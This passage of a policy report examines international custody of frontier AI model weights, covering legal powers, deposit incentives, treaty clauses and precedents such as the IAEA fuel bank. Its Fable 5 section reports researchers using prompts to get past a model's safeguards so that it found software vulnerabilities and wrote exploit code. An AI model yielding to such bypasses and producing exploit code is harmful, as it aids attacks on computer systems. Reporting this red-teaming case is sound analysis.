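| Withholding chipmaking machines, or selling them to China instead | Mostly. Carrying it out would damage the suppliers' own industries and alliances. |
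| Building a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI" | It works better if AGI is further off, because the rivals need time to build it. |
| Cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war | Almost entirely. |

The judgements in the table are inferences from MacAskill's argument, since nobody has tried these inducements or threats on a government. The inducements that work now seem to be mostly commercial, and the strongest threats don't seem believable yet. Even the commercial inducements may be weak. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so developers would welcome partners, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already raised vast sums without a treaty.

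Expecting an intelligence explosion could also make a leading state less willing to share. MacAskill argues that the United States would accept much larger sacrifices if it thought the gains were enormous. But the same belief makes getting there alone more valuable, and a president who held it might make those sacrifices for a purely American project. Expecting an explosion would help the case for custody only if the president also believed that going alone was likely to end in war, an accident or someone else winning.

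MacAskill's plan to put half the project's data centres outside the United States, one of his central terms, conflicts with current American policy. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said his government would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

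### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk, and they might have to talk for years before either would consider custody. At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

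That gap in the agreement matters for weights. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP asked about the channel, wondered whether an "incident" would include a stolen model. A duty to tell each other about thefts would be useful to both countries and wouldn't require either to deposit its weights, but a country reporting a theft would have to admit that its security had failed. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He added that both governments first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

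The Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) described a somewhat more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents, and decide what happens if one side fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. A penalty for failing to report would be a real commitment, but it would cover information about incidents, not control of the models.

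The November summit in Shenzhen produced few details about AI cooperation. According to the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump on 19 November, Xi proposed more cooperation on AI safety and several other subjects, and the two governments are to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The American side had not issued an account when Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) went out. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU found no information on what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

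Still, this was a change of tone. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, described one substantive agreement, that a human should be involved in any major military operation. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the summit.

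Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue's first formal round in September, and the second was due on 27 November. According to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the task set for the second round in September was to work out further steps. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would also discuss how to keep humans in control of AI, but he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

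Both governments treated AI as a contest throughout. On 16 November, days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that view, depositing the strongest American models would mean giving up a defence. The timing resembles that of 1946, when Congress closed off access to atomic secrets while Baruch was negotiating to share them.

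The chip limits give Washington something to trade. Sinocism reports that a procurement executive at a large Chinese technology company told the business magazine Caixin that losing the overseas data centres left China's model industry in a precarious position. Bessent partly disagrees, saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may already buy because it is building its own supply. Offering chips in return for limits on models would test who is right, but the United States has not publicly made such an offer.

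Experts on US-China relations expect little more than notification of incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, VOA reports. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The United States was in a more favourable position when it founded Intelsat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

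Other governments have gone further in their public statements. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released the September statement that asks UN members to consider a new international institution and asks developers to give independent evaluators access. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are among the signatories. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* counts 20 countries and the European Union as backers, one country fewer than Stanciuc's report.

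As their publishers and the press describe them, none of these agreements or statements proposes that anyone deposit weights. The new institution might one day take custody of weights, but the UN's work on cyber security suggests it would not do so quickly. A group of government experts first met to discuss cyber security in 2004 and agreed on eleven norms of state behaviour in 2015. More than a decade later, the norms are still voluntary, according to The Indian Express.

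### What companies would lose and gain

Baruch did not have to persuade any company, because the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them. Private companies own nearly all of today's frontier weights. A government can put heavy pressure on companies in its territory, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but a custody scheme would be much harder to run if they resisted, because they know where the copies are and the custodian would need their engineers to make the models work.

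Companies would lose the most under sole custody. A developer earns money by running its model for customers, so it would need the custodian's permission to do business. Any delay would be expensive, because a frontier model stays ahead of its competitors for only a few months. The company would also have to explain to its investors why an international body controls the main asset they funded.

How much a company's trade secrets are exposed depends on what it has to deposit besides the weights. The weights reveal much of the architecture but not the training data or most of the methods. A custodian that wants to run a model well would also need some of the developer's software, and each extra item would reveal more.

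In return, companies could get protection they can't easily buy. A private firm has no counterintelligence service and can't retaliate against a foreign government that steals from it. But the company's own government could provide that help without involving any other country, which gives a company worried only about theft a reason to prefer national protection.

Shared liability is harder to value. If somebody steals a model and causes a disaster with it, the developer may face ruinous claims, and a custodian might agree to bear part of them. This would appeal to the developer under sole custody, since the custodian would be in charge of security. Under escrow, the developer would still have to protect its own copy, and thieves would have a second target. After a theft, the developer might have to argue in court over which copy was stolen.

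The most promising inducement is assurance that rivals will face the same limits. A company that slows down alone expects to lose customers to competitors, and it may think those competitors are less careful. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the development of new capabilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to regulate AI and slow its advance, according to The Indian Express. Some observers suspect that the companies want rules smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Whether the companies want a slower pace or an advantage over smaller rivals, they would find an obligation on everyone more attractive than slowing down alone.

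Anthropic's actions so far suggest how far a company will go voluntarily. Amodei committed it to permanently giving independent evaluators the same level of access to its systems as its own employees. The company accepted this without waiting for its rivals, even though it exposes many secrets. But the evaluators work with models that stay on Anthropic's machines. The commitment is therefore evidence that the company supports inspection, and only limited evidence about whether it would let its weights leave those machines.

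MacAskill would instead offer companies contracts to develop his project's models. Companies that won contracts might benefit, but the others would have to stop training frontier models, because member countries would ban such training outside the project. Those companies would probably fight the treaty unless somebody compensated them.

Developers of open-weight models would reveal nothing by depositing weights that anyone can already download, such as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3. But a custodian would need Moonshot to promise not to publish its next model, and publishing is how the company competes with better-funded American labs.

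### Who deposits first

Even states that want an agreement may hesitate to act before the others. Suppose two states each have a strong model, and one of them sincerely prefers mutual custody to being the only state that keeps control of its model. On an illustrative scale, it might give 10 points to both states surrendering sole control, 8 to only the other state doing so, 5 to neither doing so, and 0 to surrendering its own model while the other state keeps one.

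If the other state deposits with probability *p*, depositing is worth 10*p* on average and holding back is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Depositing is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two governments that want custody could still both refuse because neither was confident enough that the other would deposit.

If holding out while the other side deposits is worth 12 points instead of 8, no amount of trust is enough, because the state does better by keeping its model whatever the other one does. An agreement would then need a penalty for cheating. Once the other side has deposited, cheating gains 2 points, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 2. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points, twice the value of the whole agreement. Baruch's insistence on certain punishment and his distrust of a veto that could cancel it both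 make sense in these terms.

Weights change the problem because a country can deposit a copy and keep running the original. It therefore loses little by depositing first, as long as the copy stays secret. It could even encrypt the file and keep the key until the other side had deposited its own weights. The dangerous step is deleting the copies outside the vault, which neither side wants to do first.

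Both sides could agree to delete their copies of the weights on the same day. This would remove the period in which one has complied and the other hasn't, which may be enough for two states that sincerely prefer mutual custody. But observers at the deletion couldn't detect a hidden copy elsewhere, so neither side could be confident that the other had deleted everything.

A staged deposit limits how much either side can lose at each step. One version starts with old models and moves to newer ones, so the parties can test the custodian before trusting it with anything important. Owners also give things up more readily when they have little use for them. Most countries gave up their smallpox samples after eradication, for example, though the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs.

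But AI models go out of date too quickly for this to work well. If the custodian received each model six months after release, open-weight models might already match it, at least in cyber abilities, based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far they lag behind leading models. The parties could complete every stage on schedule and never deposit anything that outsiders couldn't get elsewhere. The custodian would still have a good archive for investigators.

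The stages could instead increase the custodian's control over current models. Developers would start by submitting hashes, then deposit encrypted copies, then share the keys, and finally delete their own copies. Nobody would lose the use of a model until the last stage, so the early ones should be easy to agree on, but completing them would be little evidence that anyone would accept the last. Baruch's plan would similarly have let the Americans keep their bombs until control was working, but the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories in the meantime.

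The United States and China would have similar trouble finding equal steps today. The most valuable American weights are secret, while the best-known Chinese ones are public, so a model-for-model exchange would be lopsided. China would have to contribute something else, such as ending open releases of frontier models or letting inspectors into its data centres. Those concessions might well be as valuable as the American weights, but the two sides would have to agree on how many months of inspection equal one deposited model, and each would suspect it was making its concessions too early.

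Who deposits first is much less of a problem within one country. The American government could require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to deposit on the same day and punish any that refused, so none would have to rely on a rival's promise. States have no such authority above them. They might find it easier to begin with a model that doesn't exist yet. If several governments train one together under shared control from the start, as MacAskill proposes, none of them has to go first with that model. They would still have to decide what to do about the models their companies already have.

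## Giving the custodian legal authority

A government that agrees to deposit frontier weights must first obtain them from the company that owns them. The custodian then needs legal protection against governments that might want the weights back, including its host government. The best evidence on both problems comes from existing statutes, an American dispute over access to two models, and the agreements behind other international depositories.

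### What the US government can compel

Export control is the American power that has come closest to covering weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology companies need a licence to send abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration added weights to the list. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send closed weights anywhere abroad if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open weights. The rule also covered some weights that companies had trained abroad on chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could usually export without applying for a licence.

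The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Closed weights therefore no longer have a control category of their own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorized the rule, is still in force, so BIS could write another rule under it.

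Export controls can stop weights from leaving the country, but they can't make a company hand them over. They could also obstruct custody, because sending weights to a vault abroad is an export. A vault in the United States would face a similar problem, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. A custodian with staff from several countries would therefore need a licence or an exemption wherever it was located.

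The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to compulsion. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other work. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but keep the weights, so they could argue that the Act doesn't cover a demand for the weights. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

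The Act is more useful for finding out which models exist. In October 2023 President Biden used it to order developers of very large models to report who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could give a custodian's members an inventory of American models, but it wouldn't transfer any of them to the custodian.

A president who acted without a statute would be in a weak position. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorised him to seize them. A new law would be much safer, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, with compensation for anyone who lost some, and companies couldn't own it again until 1964. That law was easier to pass because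 there was hardly any private nuclear industry to object.

### Compensation, secrecy and speech

The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government research data to get its pesticides approved. The Court decided that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law promised secrecy when Monsanto submitted it, but not if the company knew at the time that disclosure was possible.

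Congress might use this to reduce the compensation it owes by making depositing the weights a condition of releasing a dangerous model, with terms developers would know in advance. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government couldn't take a share of growers' raisins without paying for it, even as a condition of letting them sell the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are hazardous and raisins aren't. A model that can break into computer systems seems more like a pesticide, though no court appears to have ruled on one.

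The compensation owed to a developer would depend mainly on the type of custody. A developer loses only some of the model's secrecy under escrow, but under sole custody it could claim everything the model would have earned. A single model goes out of date quickly, which limits such a claim, but an order covering all of a company's future models would take most of the value of the business. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, so its investors would have large sums to contest.

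Trade-secret law protects weights only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A deposit under a strict duty of confidentiality should meet that test. After a leak, the company could sue the thief if it could identify them, but it might not be able to sue the custodian, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without permission, but this doesn't cover the staff of an international body. Members would need to pass equivalent laws for the custodian's employees.

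A company might also claim that its weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The nearest cases concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read weights the way they read source code, so the argument for protecting weights is weaker.

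This uncertainty matters less for a secret deposit than for a ban on publication. To control the only copies of a model, a custodian would need the government to stop the developer from releasing the weights. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. In older film censorship cases, they insisted on short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A custody law could include both without much harm to its purpose.

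### China and the European Union

Chinese law probably gives the government enough power to compel a deposit. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to help with state intelligence work, and a company would have little chance of resisting an order in court. The government can also prevent a deposit, because it requires licences for exports of certain technologies. It added recommendation algorithms to the list in 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Other members of a custody treaty would therefore have to rely on Beijing to enforce it in China. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could also restrict future releases of its companies' open models.

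The EU has power to inspect models but no clear power to take custody of them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the provider for access, through an interface or by other technical means. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That gives the EU some leverage over American companies that want European customers, but the weights are mostly on servers in the United States, where the Commission can't seize them.

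### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can withdraw access to a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber security work.

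A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for government review of frontier models. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary opposed to the shutdown.

Researchers at Amazon then used particular prompts to get past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable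 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, starting immediately. Commerce can send one without consulting the public first. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), its Bureau of Industry and Security had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

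The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor weaknesses. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the government hasn't published evidence that would settle it.

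Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce sent a letter allowing a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter did not restore access to Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic was still working with the government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos.

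*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises the company had to make in return: to find and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department said it could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but customers in other countries had no say in defining those interests.

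The order's legal basis was uncertain. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as Mayer Brown points out. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument that giving someone access to a model "releases" its technology. But a user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or code. The government might respond that access lets rivals distil the model. The essay argues that this response would probably fail, because the deemed-export rule excludes programs in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

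A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to decide the case.

These doubts wouldn't help a custodian much, because it would hold the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export controls. Giving someone access to weights probably counts as a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for stopping a deposit than it had for shutting down Fable.

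The American government may not even need a legal order to restrict access to a model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the government asked it to, although Sobhan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't think the process was optimal. A promise of access from an American company, or from a custodian running a model in the United States, therefore holds only as long as the American government allows it.

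Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", and the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might turn off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with it for decades.

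### How a government could bind itself

The United States would need more than a treaty to limit its own power over the custodian. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress can also override a treaty in those courts by passing a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

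The law implementing a custody treaty would need to exempt deposits, foreign staff and agreed uses of the weights from export licensing, and stop the Commerce Department from revoking the exemption by letter. A right to have a court restore access within days would also help, because winning a lawsuit is of little use if the model is out of date by then. Congress could still repeal the law, but that would take longer than sending a letter and would happen in public.

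Keeping a usable copy in another country would protect access better than any statute, though that country could then take the model. The custodian would still need chips there, and the November 2026 rule gives the United States some control over many of those. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives a China-based company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the BIS measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

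A joint facility that served Chinese companies might well exceed that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access", which usually means renting computing power. It is unclear whether sending questions to a model would count. A custody treaty with China as a member should settle this before anyone buys the chips.

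### Who owns the deposit

A custody treaty could leave ownership with the depositor, transfer it to the custodian, or give members joint ownership. This choice would settle much less about who may do what with weights than it would for a gold bar. Copyright may not protect weights, because a computer calculates them and American copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, owning weights may mean little more than having the file and being able to keep it secret.

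The treaty should therefore specify who may copy, run, alter and destroy the weights, and who may sell the outputs. It should also cover models made from the deposited one through fine-tuning or distillation. Otherwise, a member could train a new model on the deposited model's outputs and claim that the treaty didn't apply to it.

Bankruptcy is another reason to be specific. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier developers commercially fragile because they depend heavily on continued investment. If one failed, its creditors would want to sell its weights, possibly including the copy in the vault. A buyer might also refuse to honour the deposit agreement. National law has to recognise that the custodian's rights survive both insolvency and a takeover.

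### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium is probably the best working model for the legal side of custody. It holds reactor fuel for countries that lose their usual supply and can't restore it through the market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed the bank in 2006 and offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the money, and the IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010.

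The IAEA owns the uranium. It bought 90 tonnes from French and Kazakh suppliers, enough to run a typical large reactor for about three years, and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The plant's operator looks after the uranium under Kazakh safety and security law, while the agency controls its release.

Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement in August 2015. The agreement builds on the agency's general privileges, which protect its property from search, seizure and other interference, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". These privileges protect the uranium from interference by Kazakhstan's government and parliament as well as its courts.

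Kazakhstan has no ocean coast, so the agency also needed routes across its neighbours. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and later made arrangements with China. The French uranium arrived in October 2019, after travelling by sea to Russia and then by rail. A drive containing model weights can also cross several borders, and each country on the way could stop it. The custodian could send encrypted weights by one route and the key by another, provided that every government involved had agreed in advance not to inspect or detain either shipment.

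The release rules are unusually clear. A country can buy fuel only if its supply has broken down in exceptional circumstances and it can't find a replacement. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA, and the agency must have no unresolved concerns that it has diverted nuclear material. It pays in advance at the market price and may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without permission. The agency's director general applies these criteria, so the country doesn't need a new vote of the board. Members of a weights custodian would have to decide how much to leave to votes, but agreeing on criteria before a crisis would leave them less to argue about during one.

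The contributions of about $150 million paid for the uranium and were meant to cover 20 years of operation, an average of $7.5 million a year. A vault that only stored encrypted weights might have a similar budget, but one that had to resist the best intelligence services or that ran the models would cost much more.

The bank had some advantages that a weights custodian would lack. It could buy uranium from competing suppliers, while a particular frontier model has only one owner. Kazakhstan also had little reason to take the bank's uranium, since it is the world's largest uranium producer. No country appears to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has tested the release rules or the transit agreements in an emergency.

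### Estonia's data embassy

States can also protect their data on another state's territory. After cyberattacks disrupted Estonian government, bank and media websites in 2007, Estonia began looking for somewhere to keep copies of its most important records. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and now keeps backups in a government data centre there, including its population, land and business registers. If Estonia lost its own servers, or its territory, it could keep running parts of the state from these copies.

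People call the site a data embassy, but its protection comes from the 2017 agreement, which borrows from diplomatic law, and not from being an ordinary diplomatic mission. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the data centre without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. The agreement shows that two states can protect servers this way with little new law.

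Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg faced easier conditions than a weights vault would. The two countries are allies in NATO and the EU, and Estonia keeps the original data at home. Luxembourg could do little with the Estonian land register, while the host of a weights vault might be able to use the weights. Legal immunity would make open seizure a breach of the treaty, but it wouldn't help anyone detect secret copying.

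United States law leaves a further gap in the protection of international organisations. Under a 1945 statute, the president decides which organisations receive immunity there and can later limit or withdraw it. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this statute gives them only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can often sue over commercial activities. People might therefore be able to sue a custodian that sold access to models. It would need stronger protection in the treaty and in the law that implements it.

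### Russia's money at Euroclear

Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. Russia's central bank kept a large part of its foreign reserves there. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions involving those reserves. Euroclear obeyed, and the central bank could no longer use the roughly €190 billion it held there.

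Russia still formally owned the assets, but the EU gradually tightened its control over them. As bonds matured, Euroclear accumulated cash and earned billions of euros in interest on it. In 2024 the EU directed most of the resulting profit to Ukraine. EU governments had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months until December 2025, when they made it indefinite. Russia's central bank then sued Euroclear in Moscow.

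There were strong reasons for the freeze, and many lawyers defend it as a lawful response to Russia's aggression. It matters for a custodian of weights because Euroclear had no real choice. As a Belgian company, it must follow Belgian and EU law, whatever it may have promised a depositor. Central banks' assets normally have strong protection from foreign courts, but governments imposed this freeze by regulation. A host agreement that protected weights only from court orders would leave them exposed to the same kind of government action.

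A custodian with the IAEA's immunities would be better protected than Euroclear, but the host would still control the roads, the electricity supply and the police outside. Governments that expected to quarrel with the host might insist on a second site elsewhere, or refuse to deposit at all. The Euroclear case has presumably made China and Russia more wary of leaving valuable assets in Europe.

Custodians of gold have also faced disputes over who may give instructions on a depositor's behalf. Venezuela's government spent years trying to recover about 31 tonnes of gold from the Bank of England. Britain had recognised a rival as president, and its courts followed that decision. If a coup or disputed election left two governments claiming the same model weights, the custodian would need a rule for deciding between them. The safest rule is probably to release nothing until the members agree on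 who represents the country.

### Paying for a leak

If weights leaked from the vault, the developer would want compensation for its lost business, and victims of any attack might have much larger claims. A custodian with immunity and a small budget could leave all of them unpaid. Something similar happened in 1985, when the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin, ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds. British courts held that its creditors couldn't make the member states pay, although the governments later settled for part of the debt.

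The 1972 Space Liability Convention has a better solution. If an international organisation accepts the convention, it and any of its members that have also joined are jointly liable for damage from its spacecraft. Victims claim from the organisation first and can turn to those members if it hasn't paid the agreed amount within six months. A custody treaty could use the same procedure and have members pay into a fund in advance.

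Under escrow, tracing a leak to the developer's copy or the custodian's would be harder than tracing a fallen satellite to the country that launched it. The treaty could make each of them pay a fixed share of the damages when nobody can identify the source, which would avoid years of argument and give both a reason to guard their copies. The treaty would also have to protect the host country. In 2025, when the EU debated lending Russia's frozen assets to Ukraine, Belgium demanded that other EU countries share the legal and financial risks, because Euroclear, which held most of the assets, is in Belgium. A country that agrees to host the weights would probably ask for the same.

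### Leaving the treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It kept the nuclear facilities and knowledge it had acquired as a member.

Withdrawal from sole custody raises the same problem that made the plutonium talks fail. A state might withdraw during a crisis to get its model back, but few states would join a treaty that never returned deposits.

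A long notice period might be an acceptable compromise. If the period were a year, open-weight models would probably have caught up with much of what the departing state got back. The state would have to keep depositing new models during that year, since it could otherwise use the time to build a lead. No treaty could physically force it to deposit them, so other members would want the right to suspend its access as soon as it stopped.

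### Clauses for a custody treaty

A treaty for escrow could omit some of the following clauses, while one for sole custody would need all of them.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every member passes a law requiring its companies to deposit before the treaty takes effect | A government signs but has no power to obtain the weights |
| Members agree who compensates depositors and how to calculate the amount | Companies delay deposits with lawsuits |
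| Members exempt deposits, the custodian's foreign staff and its chips from export controls | One government cuts off access by letter, as the United States did in June 2026 |
| The treaty lists who may copy, run, alter or destroy the weights, including after a bankruptcy or takeover | Creditors or new owners claim the deposit, or a member makes an unregulated model from it |
| Premises, records, keys and weights are immune from executive, legislative and court action | The host freezes the deposit, as the EU froze Russia's reserves |
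| The custodian keeps a second site in another state | The host blocks the only vault without formally seizing it |
| Every state on a transfer route agrees not to inspect or detain the shipment | A transit state stops the weights or copies them |
| Members set release criteria before the first deposit | They argue over the rules during an emergency |
| The custodian releases nothing while two governments claim to represent a depositor | A rival government takes the weights |
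| A fund pays for leaks, with members liable if it runs out | Victims and developers can't recover their losses |
| Withdrawal requires long notice, and duties continue during it | A state leaves in a crisis and immediately regains sole control of a leading model |
| Arbitrators can order temporary measures within days | The model is out of date before anyone decides the dispute |
| If the custodian closes, it returns or destroys each deposit under supervision | Weights remain in a vault that nobody is responsible for |

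## Taking the weights in and checking for remaining copies

When a law makes a company deposit "its model", the custodian's staff have to work out which files that covers, receive them without leaking anything, and check that they are the model the company has been running. Under sole custody, they also have to establish that no other copy survives. Researchers have tested parts of this process on fairly small models and single machines, but nobody appears to have tried all of it on a frontier model.

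### Which files to ask for

By the time developers release a model, they have many versions of it. Besides the final weights and training checkpoints, there may be versions fine-tuned for particular jobs and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. These are usually compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and often reduces the model's ability only slightly. A company that surrendered only the original file could therefore keep a nearly equivalent model.

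Weights are also hard to run faithfully without supporting material. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) lists what a register would have to specify before two parties could agree that they were running the same model. The list includes the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the rule for choosing the next token and the software version.

What the custodian should ask for depends on the type of custody:

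| Item | Escrow | Sole custody |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Deposit the version in service | Deposit one copy and erase the rest |
| Earlier checkpoints | Deposit the last few and fingerprint the others | Deposit or erase all of them |
| Fine-tuned and compressed versions | Deposit those in service | Deposit or erase all of them |
| Tokenizer, settings and software for running the model | Deposit a copy | Deposit a copy, and let the developer keep its own |
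| Training data and code | Fingerprint only | Fingerprint only |

A developer that keeps its training data and code could build the model again. Taking them away would also stop it from building anything else, which few companies would accept. The risk of rebuilding may be tolerable if governments also limit training because, according to Scher and colleagues, it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether someone is misusing an existing one.

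An inventory is more believable if it was made before anyone had a reason to falsify it. In a working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests requiring developers to register a fingerprint of every checkpoint with at least one independent body, both during and after training. The body would learn that the files existed without seeing them.

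### Recording the fingerprint

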